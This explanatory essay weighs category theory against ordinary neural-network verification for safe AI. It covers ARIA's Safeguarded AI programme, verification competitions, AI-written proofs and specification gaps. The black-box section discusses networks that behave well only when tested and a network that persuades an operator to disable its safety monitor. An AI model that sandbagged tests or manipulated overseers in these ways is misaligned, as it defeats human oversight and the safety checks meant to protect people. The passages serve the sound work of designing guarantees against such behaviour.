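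String diagrams of MDPs suit tasks that follow one another, but a car's camera, network and brakes run at the same time. Watanabe and colleagues expect the interfaces of parallel components to need much more information than the probabilities of reaching exits. Earlier work on parallel MDPs uses contracts, in which each component meets its condition if the others meet theirs. Engineers often know what the contracts should be, but software can't always find them.

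Compositional reinforcement learning trains a separate policy for each subtask and then combines them. The Pareto-curve paper mentions a design by Neary and colleagues (2022) in which each subtask has one exit the agent should reach, and every other exit counts as an error. This design avoids trade-offs between exits but excludes tasks where two outcomes are both useful.

In *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025), Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu define a category whose objects are Markov decision processes (MDPs) that stand for tasks, and they combine tasks with pushouts. A pushout glues two objects along a part they share. Its universal property is that if both tasks also map into a third model in a way that agrees on the shared part, exactly one map from the glued task to that model is compatible with both maps. For example,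 if one task ends with a robot holding a cup at a table and the next begins there, the pushout contains both tasks and a single copy of the shared situation. They also use the category to describe safety requirements and symmetries.

The universal property defines the combined task, which helps if two teams have modelled the subtasks separately, but it doesn't determine how well the trained policies will perform. If the first policy tends to leave the robot holding the cup by its rim and the second learned mostly from cups held by the handle, the chain does worse than the product of the two test scores, as in the two-part example.

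### ARIA's programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to turn this kind of theory into working tools. In the original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper". AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of some part of the world and a safety specification, then search for a proof that a trained controller satisfies the specification. The controller could run only if a small, verified checker accepted the proof. The proof had to show that the probability of an unsafe outcome was below a fixed limit for each starting condition in an agreed family.

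One sample specification caps at one in ten thousand the probability that a controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Stating this requires a modelling language that can describe the people and the power grid as well as the network. Dalrymple wanted a language that could combine many existing kinds of model, and proposed building it on a compositional "doctrine of dynamical systems".

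The programme's three parts were to build the language and the proof checker, to train controllers that were both verifiable and better than uncertified ones, and to use such a system in an industry such as electricity or supply chains. *Category-theoretic systems theory* (Corfield, 2025) places DOTS at the centre of the approach. At the Bristol meeting in August 2025 that Baez described, the Topos Institute demonstrated how to build models in CatColab, its collaborative software based on category theory.

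The plan changed that autumn. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog, reports that many teams had been designing separate formalisms, which Myers was supposed to integrate. By November, Dalrymple had released all but a few of the teams from the main project. The remaining work was a "categorical core" for programming with categorical concepts, DOTS, and some example applications. Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others had until September 2026 to write a 300-page account of how these parts fit together.

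On 28 November 2025, ARIA announced that it was abandoning the next stage of the machine-learning strand. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the strand would have funded were likely to arrive anyway. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable to him than when the programme began, and he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

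The reasoning is sound for the parts of the plan that involve writing models and searching for proofs. It is weaker for the controllers, because a better prover can find a proof only if one exists, and somebody still has to train a network that satisfies the specification.

ARIA's programme then dropped its planned second call for projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. In the May 2026 thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that another reason for the change was the reduced likelihood of a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers.

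The programme still relies on category theory. Ammann's thesis states that "our bet on what makes this achievable is categorical and diagrammatic foundations". The argument is that circuits, Petri nets and string diagrams are all diagrams in the categorical sense, so one language could express them all and let people combine them. The programme's most ambitious aim is to do for uncertain knowledge what Codd's 1970 relational model did for databases. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

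### What the tools have verified so far

Ammann's thesis doesn't name any system that the programme's own tools have verified. Its main example of success is the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people aboard. That work was part of HACMS, an earlier programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. It is good evidence that formal verification can make software secure, but it doesn't show whether categorical foundations make verification easier.

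The published results from ARIA's applications are at an earlier stage. A team working on drug supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved. Someone could later verify a controller against these models.

The theory is also unfinished. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still marks Capucci's project on specification languages for DOTS-style systems as active. *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (Nachmany, August 2026) presents work on hyperdoctrines, a categorical form of predicate logic. An auditor needs this kind of logic to state what a joined system must do, and researchers are still developing it.

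The turn to cybersecurity also changes what a successful demonstration would show. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An AI model might write the firewall, but the firewall itself is ordinary code. A proof of its correctness would be valuable and would hold however the code was written, but it would not show that anyone can verify a system with a neural network running inside it. Ammann's thesis still includes neural controllers in the language's scope, so the programme may return to that question.

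### Does it matter that the network is a black box?

In a comment on Baez's post, Capucci, who works on the programme, describes it as "next-gen control theory". The aim is to use machine learning to run safety-critical processes that human experts now mostly run, such as balancing an electricity grid. He adds that the toolkit largely combines existing methods, and that using them all at once is new. The published work fits this description better than the more ambitious claim of a new theory of neural networks.

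Another commenter, Alex, objects that the programme seems to accept networks as black boxes and filter their outputs. Alex argues that networks can be deceptive, so controlling them may require a detailed theory of what happens inside them. Baez replies that Dalrymple is designing the box and deliberately leaving open what goes in it.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on the network's role in the safety argument. Suppose a network drives a vehicle whose speed can't exceed 20 metres per second and whose brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs at most 40 metres to stop. A separate monitor measures the gap to any stationary obstacle ten times a second and applies the brakes if the gap is 42 metres or less. The vehicle can travel at most 2 metres between measurements, so if it starts more than 42 metres from an obstacle, it always stops in time.

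This guarantee holds for all weights, even if the network is deceptive or selects actions to cause a crash, because the proof doesn't assume that the network behaves well. It avoids the weakness of the bound over all schedulers by removing the dangerous actions. Ammann's thesis includes designs like this, in which a monitor can hand control to a backup.

In the two-part example, by contrast, if the 0.98 for part B comes from tests, the figure would be worthless for a network that behaves well only when it detects a test. No theorem about composition would reveal this behavior, but looking inside the network might. A proof about the trained weights that covers every input could also reveal it, and would supply the 0.98 without requiring anyone to understand how the network works.

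The monitor also has limits. The proof no longer applies on ice that reduces braking to 2 metres per second every second, because the vehicle then needs 100 metres to stop. The design also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can brake, but a power grid can't simply switch off, and a system that gives medical advice may do harm by giving no advice. Finally, the proof covers only the connections in the diagram. A network's messages to the operator might persuade them to disable the monitor, and the calculation omits that risk if the diagram has no wire from the network to the operator.

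## Comparison with ordinary verification

Researchers in ordinary neural network verification have spent about a decade writing programs that search for proofs covering every input to a trained network, almost entirely without category theory. Category theory makes learned systems more checkable only if it allows checks that those programs don't already perform.

### Bounds passed from layer to layer

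For x between 0 and 1, consider the function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5). Up to x = 0.5, the second term is zero, so f(x) = x. Beyond that, f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The outputs therefore range from 0 to 0.5. This range is easy to work out by hand, but a verifier needs a method that still works with thousands of neurons.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes an interval for each neuron from the intervals before it. Here u lies in [0, 1]. Since x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], v lies in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting these intervals gives a minimum of 0 − 0.5 and a maximum of 1 − 0, so the method returns [−0.5, 1]. This interval contains the true range, so anything proved from it is true (the method is sound), but it is three times as wide. The extra width arises because the method does not account for u and v depending on the same x, so it includes combinations that no x produces,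 such as u = 0 with v = 0.5.

This analysis is compositional because each step uses only the intervals it receives. But mapping a function to its tightest bounds is not a functor, for much the same reason that mapping it to its steepest slope isn't. Combining the tightest bounds for the two layers gives [−0.5, 1], while the tightest bounds for the whole function are [0, 0.5]. Category theorists would call the mapping lax, because the combined bounds contain the tightest ones but need not equal them, though using the term doesn't tighten the bounds.

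Better verifiers bound each ReLU with straight lines. Since x is never negative, u is exactly x. For z between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(z) lies below the line ½(z + 0.5) and above the line αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. Substituting z = x − 0.5 gives v ≤ x/2, so f(x) ≥ x/2, which is never negative. It also gives f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 0.5). This upper bound reaches 1 when α = 0, but is 0.5 everywhere when α = 1, which is the exact maximum of f. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

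Good slopes are usually not enough in larger networks, so verifiers also split the problem into cases. Splitting at x = 0.5 gives the exact range here, because v is zero and f(x) = x when x ≤ 0.5, while for x ≥ 0.5 both terms are linear and the x's cancel, leaving 0.5. Plain intervals benefit much less from splitting, because a piece of width w above 0.5 has an upper bound of 0.5 + w. Proving that f never exceeds 0.51 would take pieces no wider than 0.01. Fifty neurons that could each be on or off give up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) cases, so verifiers use the linear bounds to discard whole groups at once.

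Rewriting the network can also help. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, f(x) equals 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x) for these inputs, and plain intervals give exactly [0, 0.5] for that formula. A program that searched for equal networks with tighter bounds would be a good use of categorical rewriting rules. A tool called Relusplitter does the opposite, turning a network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify. Equal networks can therefore differ greatly in what anyone can prove about them in practice.

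### What the best verifiers can prove

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (about 94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

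The networks had between 100 and 138 million parameters. Many of the properties concerned robustness to small changes in an image. Others concerned the turn advice of 45 small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, or whether a network that predicts power flows stays close to physical limits. Some were monotonicity properties, which require a larger input to give a larger output.

The 94% makes verification look easier than it is. The teams vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and some of the problems for the largest network involve changing only a single pixel. The two vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters each and classify only about 60% of images correctly.

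One benchmark's designer also ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from networks trained specifically for provable robustness. It timed out on 2,994 of them, even with 1,000 seconds for each. One of these networks classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and the verifier could certify 66.0% when each colour value was allowed to change by 2 parts in 255. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but the verifier could certify only 60.3% and timed out on 14%.

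Counterexamples are easy to check by running the network, except in borderline cases where rounding decides the result. Claims that no counterexample exists are harder to check, because the competition doesn't yet require a proof. One tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal. The method in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* has the same weakness, because its theorem prover has to use the network solver's result without checking it.

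### Certificates that are themselves networks

Bounding a network's output doesn't show that the system it controls will stay safe for as long as it runs. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes proofs that combine a rule setting out the conditions a certificate must meet with a function, often a trained network, that meets them.

Suppose a car starts within 1 metre of the centre of its lane and must stay within 2 metres. Each second, the controller halves the car's distance x from the centre, and then the wind moves the car by up to 0.5 metres. Let B(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1.5, which is |x| − 1.5. B meets three conditions:

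- It is negative at every starting position.
- It is positive everywhere outside the lane.
- If it is zero or less now, it is zero or less a second later, because |x| is then at most 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.25.

So the car is inside the lane at every step, however long it drives. B is a very small neural network, and a verifier can check all three conditions.

How B was found doesn't matter, because a bad certificate fails the check. But the certificate depends on the controller. If retraining produces a controller that removes only a tenth of the distance each second, the third condition fails. No other certificate would work either, because a steady wind can then push the car from 1 metre to 1.4, then 1.76, then 2.08.

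The competition includes problems like this, with two to six variables describing the state of the system. Each problem combines the certificate, the controller and a model of the system in a single network. Ordinary verification can therefore already give guarantees about a whole system if the system is small and someone has modelled it.

### All weights or trained weights

The table compares guarantees that follow from the architecture with proofs about one trained network.

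| | For all weights | For trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Also holds for untrained networks, so it can't include anything learned | Can include learned behaviour, often only near particular inputs |
| Cost | One proof at design time, and possibly lower accuracy if the equation doesn't suit the task | Computing time for every network and property, with timeouts on hard problems |
| Reach | Networks of any size, but only properties that the architecture forces | Any property that someone can write as a formula, but mostly small networks |
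| After retraining | Still holds | Needs a new check |

Ordinary verification can also expand to cover properties that are otherwise built into a network's design. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that the field's problems are increasingly about languages. The competition has since adopted a new specification language, which can describe several runs of the same network. Users can now ask an ordinary verifier whether swapping a trained network's inputs swaps its outputs, even if the designers didn't build in that property.

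The two kinds of guarantee are most useful together. Suppose a network takes ten readings between 0 and 1, and its architecture ensures that their order doesn't affect the output. To bound the output, a verifier then needs to consider only readings in increasing order, which make up 1/3,628,800 of the input space. The verifier still has to check whatever depends on training, but over a much smaller set of inputs. This saving needs only group theory. The earlier bound on the recurrent network's state also combined the two kinds of guarantee, but didn't need groups.

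### Proofs written by AI

Proofs about ordinary software have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Each test became a statement that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

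Claude wrote no-crash proofs for 239 fuzz-test entry points in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The small trusted core of the Rocq proof assistant checked the proofs, so nobody has to read them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their length at about 180 million lines and reports that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion lines.

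The guarantees apply only to single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget, running on a model of Linux and RISC-V, a processor design that is rare in personal computers. They also do not rule out a library returning a wrong answer without crashing.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program for the much more common x86 design. Like Anthropic's proofs, it concerns the compiled program, so an auditor doesn't have to trust the compiler. But no proof covers everything. The post *who watches the watchers* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime software.

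All these proofs are about ordinary code. In neural network verification, AI has so far helped most visibly with writing the verifiers. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build one called Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the competition, solving 3,108 problems. Verifiers are now less work to write, but a hard problem can still have an enormous number of cases to check.

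Automated proof writing weakens part of the argument for category theory. A general theorem that replaces a dozen separate proofs is much less useful if an AI system can write all twelve overnight. Sargsyan's point about avoiding new proofs after retraining also matters less where those proofs can be automated, although for large networks they still take a lot of computation or are impossible. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) notes that AI has changed how much work it takes to produce proofs but "has not, by itself, changed the cost of trusting them".

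### The specification becomes the bottleneck

Anthropic's project could reuse a specification already implicit in the fuzz tests, but most projects have to write one. Succinct, a company that used Claude to check a cryptographic proof system, reported in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that the definitions and statements people had to trust were harder to write than the proofs.

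AI can write specifications too, but it often gets them wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI system had to translate into Lean the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the assumption 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable. The paper also cites an agent whose formal versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in emphasising this problem, but the figures come from other researchers.

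A categorical specification can have the same fault. As shown earlier, no continuous operations on the numbers from 0 to 1 obey all the laws of Boolean logic. A theorem about "every network that obeys these laws exactly" would therefore be true but useless, because there are no such networks. Seeing this requires an argument about fixed points that many engineers would miss, whereas school arithmetic is enough to see that 3ˣ = 5 has no whole-number solution. This counts against categorical specifications, since fewer people can audit them.

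One advantage of category-theoretic specifications is that people can reuse them. Suppose a specialist needs ten days to audit a general definition, plus half a day per system to confirm that it fits, while auditing a separate specification written for each system takes an engineer two days. The general definition then takes less total time from the seventh system onward, although a mistake in it would affect every system that uses it. But reuse doesn't require category theory. Anthropic applied one no-crash property, which any programmer can understand, to 239 entry points.

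Auditors who can't read a specification can still look for two systems that satisfy it, one acceptable and one unacceptable, as suggested for the first premise. If no system satisfies the specification, as with the exact Boolean laws, its assumptions are impossible to meet. AI could do much of the searching, and an engineer can run any network it finds.

On balance, categorical specifications are the better choice, because they make proofs easier, when the same structure appears in many systems and specialists have already examined it, as with symmetries and lists. If people will use a specification only once, it is safer to write it in a form that more of them can read.

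### Where the model ends

Even a specification that everybody understands covers only what its model includes. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* explains that a proof gives assurance about how well software matches its specification, but not about the match "between the spec and the world". A mismatch between the specification and the world is called the specification gap.

Andrew Dickson's essay *limitations on formal verification for ai safety* uses this gap to criticise the plan by Dalrymple and colleagues for guaranteed safe AI. Dickson argues that the plan goes far beyond the modelling engineers do for buildings and bridges, because it adds a formal safety specification and the hope of very strong proofs. Dickson thinks physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete symbolic rules the plan would need.

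Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with Max Tegmark, replied that physicists do have complete laws for everyday phenomena. He added that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they don't need a method that works on every possible system. Another commenter objected that knowing the laws isn't enough, because nobody can use quantum field theory to predict in detail how water freezes without consulting experiments along the way.

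The objection holds for proofs that start from fundamental physics, but engineers rarely need those. A proof that a car stops in 40 metres needs only a reliable figure for its braking. That figure comes from measurement, so the conclusion is only as certain as the measurement.

Another reply to Omohundro is harder to answer because it concerns software, where exact rules exist. A proof that a program will never send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server would need a model of every server the program might contact, including its undiscovered bugs. Proving that the program itself resists attack is much easier, because the specification only has to describe the program. ARIA's toolkit could help connect a model of the program to a model of the server, but someone would still have to supply the server's model.

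Omohundro then clarified that he aimed to protect infrastructure from AI attacks. He also wants trusted systems to accept designs from an untrusted AI only if the designs come with proofs. This is a more realistic goal than proving an AI system harmless, and recent progress in AI-written proofs supports it.

### Trying to write equations for honesty

There is no accepted equation for honesty or harmlessness, but it is easy to write equations that an honest system should usually satisfy. Suppose a system answers yes or no when asked whether a statement is true. Rewording the statement shouldn't change the answer, and negating the statement should reverse it. The first condition is an invariance and the second is an equivariance, like those for images.

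A system that gives the wrong answer every time satisfies both. An engineer could exclude it by requiring the system to answer yes to "p and q" exactly when it answers yes to p and yes to q. If p is true and q is false, the system that is always wrong says yes to "p and q" but no to p, so it breaks this rule. But many wrong systems still pass. With 20 independent facts, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to answer that satisfy all the laws of logic, and only one of them is correct.

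Checking that answers are correct wouldn't show whether a system is honest, because a liar can tell the truth by accident and an honest person can be mistaken. An equation for honesty would have to compare the system's answers with whatever it represents internally as true. Category theory can state such a condition, because it has the same form as causal abstraction. But it also has the same weakness, so someone would first have to limit the translations and decide which internal values count as beliefs. The logical equations are still useful as tests. If a system answers yes to both a statement and its negation, an auditor knows that one answer is wrong without needing to know which.

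Ordinary verification has the same difficulty with harmlessness. The competition's closest problems to harmlessness come from a benchmark called safeNLP. They concern chatbots that should disclose that they aren't human and chatbots that might give harmful medical advice. Each problem starts with a sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot, and uses variations with the same meaning. Each variation is converted into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier tries to prove that a small classifier gives the correct label everywhere in the smallest box that contains all the lists.

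The box is a poor approximation of the set of sentences that mean the same thing. If each sentence were represented by two numbers instead of 30, variations at (0, 0) and (1, 1) would give a box that also contains (1, 0), which might belong to a sentence with a different meaning. Another rewording at (1.2, 0.5) would fall outside the box, so the proof wouldn't cover it. Even a perfect classifier only recognises the question. If another model writes the answer, that answer can still contain a claim to be human.

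## Whether the abstraction predicts anything

Ordinary tools can already do many of the checks described so far, but a mathematical description can also be valuable for predicting something nobody knew. Critics doubt that category theory does this for neural networks. They object that it fits every network and so rules nothing out, that plainer mathematics can always replace it, and that large-scale training makes built-in structure unnecessary. One can test these objections by asking what particular results predicted, whether anyone tested the predictions, and whether they would have been as easy to find without category theory.

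### A language that fits every network

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has more content the more it forbids. By this standard, a framework that covers every possible network predicts nothing about any of them. The position paper by Gavranović and colleagues is open to this objection because its title refers to "all architectures". *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) has an even broader scope, covering designs as different as reinforcement learning and AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run. Its definition of an architecture fixes which modules an agent has and how they connect, but not the algorithms inside them. In its example of a car assembly line, either a worker or a robot can tighten the wheel bolts without changing the order of the steps. An auditor,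 though, often needs to know whether each module does its job properly, which this definition does not settle.

Defenders reply that category theory is a language and should be judged by the theories written in it. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (Abbott and Zardini, 2026) compares its role in deep learning to that of group theory in physics. Group theory alone predicts nothing about particles, but in 1962 Murray Gell-Mann used a particular group to predict a new particle, the omega-minus, which experimenters found in 1964.

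The comparison is fair, but it means somebody has to use category theory to state a specific theory that could turn out to be false. Sargsyan's prediction of a constant error per letter was specific enough, and the measurements didn't match it. Gavranović makes another specific claim in a comment on Baez's *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024), that transformers learn symmetries from data but fail at tasks defined by structured recursion, such as folds over lists. Pruthi and colleagues' experiments partly support him, since transformers trained only on final answers couldn't compose functions, while those trained to write out each step often could.

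However, Gavranović based the claim on experiments that other researchers had already published. The position paper describes symmetries and folds with the same kind of algebra, so the algebra alone gives no reason to expect transformers to learn one but not the other. The difference must come from facts about transformers and how people train them.

### Graph networks and algorithms

*Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (Dudzik and Veličković, 2022) used category theory to get a more useful prediction. A graph neural network stores a list of numbers at each node of a graph and updates it using messages from neighbouring nodes. Dynamic programming solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller ones. The two can look very similar. For example, the Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a starting town to every other town. It repeatedly updates each town's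 distance by adding each neighbour's current distance to the length of the road between them and keeping the smallest total.

Dudzik and Veličković describe both computations with the same three steps: copy the inputs to where they are needed, combine them into messages, and merge the messages at their destinations. The sets that index the inputs, messages and outputs, and the maps between those sets, determine the wiring.

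Specifying an algorithm in category-theoretic terms can show what a network lacks. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds the shortest distance between every pair of towns. If the best known route from A to C is 9 kilometres, but A to B is 2 and B to C is 3, it replaces the 9 with 5. Each answer is for a pair of towns, but each message used to compute it involves three. With 100 towns, there are 10,000 ordered pairs and 1,000,000 ordered triples (counting repeats), so the connections in a network that sends one message per pair don't match the algorithm's.

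This suggests that a network with a message for each triple should learn such algorithms more easily. Dudzik and Veličković tested this prediction on CLRS, a benchmark in which networks learn to imitate textbook algorithms, and this design helped on tasks about pairs of nodes.

Anyone who writes out the Floyd–Warshall rule can see that it involves three towns, so finding this wiring doesn't require category theory. AlphaFold 2 had already used updates over triples in 2021, because the distances between three points must obey the triangle inequality. The categorical account contributes a general method for deriving the wiring from an algorithm. It doesn't guarantee that the network will run the algorithm, because training still has to teach the network to add and take minimums.

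### Unfolding the proofs

A mathematician can rewrite any categorical proof about a particular network without category theory. The network is a function between lists of numbers, so replacing every categorical term with its definition leaves an ordinary proof about functions and numbers. Critics conclude that the categorical version adds only vocabulary.

In *Category theory for data science*, Cook (2019) is "cautiously optimistic" about applications but sceptical of most claims to have found useful ones. He quotes a joke by Colin McLarty that Jean-Pierre Serre created concise tools "which Grothendieck and coworkers simplified into thousands of pages of category theory". Cook admits that Grothendieck put the new versions to good use, but thinks most people would do better with Serre's.

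The usual reply is that Python is useful even though a compiler can turn any Python program into machine instructions. Short names for complicated things make work possible that would otherwise be too long. Suppose a proof starts from one lemma and adds 20 more, each of which uses the one before it twice. Written out in full, the proof contains 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, copies of the first lemma.

This shows that unfolding a proof can be impractical, but ordinary lemmas save the same amount of work. A categorical proof should therefore be compared with the best ordinary proof, which is sometimes just as good, as in the Pareto-curve paper by Watanabe and colleagues.

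A better argument for the categorical version is that it can carry results from one field to another. Abbott and Zardini's software converts an expression into a hypergraph, a graph whose edges can join more than two nodes. The conversion discards irrelevant details of how the expression was drawn or written. It works for any symmetric monoidal category (a monoidal category in which parallel wires can cross), so the same program could serve neural networks, probabilistic processes and circuits. Wilson and Zanasi's method for training Boolean circuits is a clearer success, because it applies an idea from calculus in a setting with no limits or small steps. But the circuits that alternate forever show that good behaviour doesn't always transfer with the equations.

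### Deriving fast attention algorithms

Vincent Abbott's work on attention is a good test of the unfolding objection because its aim is practical. Attention averages over positions using weights from softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. There is one weight for each pair of positions, so a text of 10,000 tokens can produce a table of 100 million weights. Graphics processors have a small fast memory and a large slow one, and moving the table between them can take longer than the arithmetic. In 2022, Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention, which computes the same function without storing the whole table.

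It does this by processing positions in blocks. Suppose three positions have values of 10, 2 and 7, and weights of 1, 3 and 2 before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The weighted average is (10 + 6 + 14)/6 = 5. If a program handles the first two positions as one block and the third as another, the blocks have averages of 4 and 7, which aren't enough to recover the 5. If the program instead keeps each block's weighted total and total weight, it gets (16, 4) and (14, 2), which add up to (30, 6), and 30/6 is 5. The MDP components needed to output an extra number for much the same reason.

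Abbott's neural circuit diagrams draw the axes of an array as wires, which makes it easier to see which parts of a computation can run separately. In *FlashAttention on a Napkin* (2025), Abbott and Zardini used the diagrams to derive FlashAttention step by step and model its performance. They point out that FlashAttention appeared five years after the attention mechanism it speeds up, and that engineers then took years to adapt it to newer hardware. A routine way to derive such algorithms could shorten these delays.

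But FlashAttention already existed, so deriving it wasn't a new prediction. In 2018, Milakov and Gimelshein had also published a way to compute softmax piece by piece, without using category theory. A later paper by Abbott, Kamiya and colleagues (2025) is a better test. They used the diagrams to design a new variant, spherical attention, for modelling how genes regulate one another, and reported that their program ran about as fast as FlashAttention. This shows that the diagrams can guide new work. To test whether the diagrams make such work easier, researchers could give an unfamiliar operation to engineers with and without them and compare how long each group takes to write a fast program.

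*Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* turns the diagrams into a formal language that software can manipulate. The language records how an operation extends to extra axes of an array, which engineers call broadcasting. For example, applying softmax to each row of the table [[0, ln 3], [0, 0]] gives [[¼, ¾], [½, ½]], while applying it to each column gives [[½, ¾], [½, ¼]]. Both results have the same shape, so checking only array sizes won't reveal whether the designer meant rows or columns. Abbott and Zardini's notation makes the choice explicit.

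Abbott and Zardini use their formal language to describe DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which shows that the language can express a design people use in practice. But a formal description can still be wrong. Theirs gives 27 repeated layers, whereas DeepSeek's technical report gives 61, and both versions are valid in the language.

Their software also compiled an attention block into the deep learning framework PyTorch. On one batch of random inputs, the compiled block's output exactly matched that of a hand-written version. The hand-written version used linear layers from the same software, so the test could miss a mistake in those layers.

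Abbott and Zardini leave the automatic derivation of fast algorithms to future work. If that work succeeds, an auditor could get a proof that the optimised code computes the same function as the original design for all weights, apart from rounding. The proof would be useful for checking the implementation, but the function itself could still be unsafe.

### Does scale make structure unnecessary?

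In the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that make good use of growing computing power, such as search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. A commenter in *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, a 2024 online discussion, used this argument to bet against Symbolica, a company that had raised $31 million to redesign neural networks with category theory. Another commenter replied that Symbolica's networks would still learn, so Sutton's lesson wouldn't count against them as long as they improved with more computing power. A further comment said that structured methods could be valuable for writing code and proving theorems but have a poor record on classification tasks with messy boundaries.

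Structure and scale can clearly work together, as with the symmetry of reordering atoms, though the experiments on rotations gave more mixed results.

The bitter lesson is also about performance, not guarantees. A hospital might reasonably choose a structured network that is right 96% of the time over an unstructured one that is right 98% of the time, because it can prove something important about the structured one. But if the structured network is right only 60% of the time, nobody will deploy it, so the proof won't protect anyone. People who want guarantees can therefore accept structured networks that perform slightly worse at scale, but not much worse.

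### Symbolica's promises

George Morgan, a former engineer on Tesla's Autopilot, founded Symbolica to work on symbolic reasoning. Gavranović and Lessard, who led research there, wrote in another comment on Baez's 2024 post that the company first tried to make learning more efficient by rewriting hypergraphs. They said this approach proved unviable, and the company turned to categorical deep learning in late 2023.

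In April 2024, Khosla Ventures led a $31 million funding round for Symbolica, as Tong reported in *Symbolica raises $31 million to develop AI systems to compete with OpenAI*. Morgan told Goldman, in *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit* (2024), that Symbolica would build "an entire class of models that outperform the transformer", and that people would know how these models made decisions. He also told VentureBeat that the approach was "a one-way ticket to interpretability", that it could help regulate AI, and that the models could be smaller and learn from less data. The company promised a structured model of the world that would be "explainable and verifiable". Its first planned product was a coding assistant, according to Semafor's *Early OpenAI investor bets on alternative Sam Altman's approach to AI* (2024).

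The investment was not evidence for the mathematics. Vinod Khosla, the firm's founder, admitted he didn't understand the position paper. He told Goldman that an idea is important "when these really smart people gravitate to" it.

Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, calls what followed a cautionary tale. By his account, Morgan was never fully convinced by category theory and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. After continued disagreements, Morgan fired some of the category theorists and another resigned. Non-disclosure agreements prevent them from discussing it publicly. Baez concludes that if your idea helps someone raise a lot of money, they may then be able to fire you.

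The company has since built Agentica, a quite different product for building agents on top of language models. All five posts that Symbolica listed on its blog between December 2025 and March 2026 are about it. Agentica lets a model write and run Python code, keep objects in memory, and hand parts of a task to other agents. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports its effect on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The table gives scores on the public puzzles and the cost per puzzle.

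| Language model | Alone | With Agentica |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% ($1.37) | 49.58% ($10.40) |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81% on 107 of the 120 puzzles ($2.05) | 70.27% ($5.03) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% ($3.81) | 85.28% ($6.94) |

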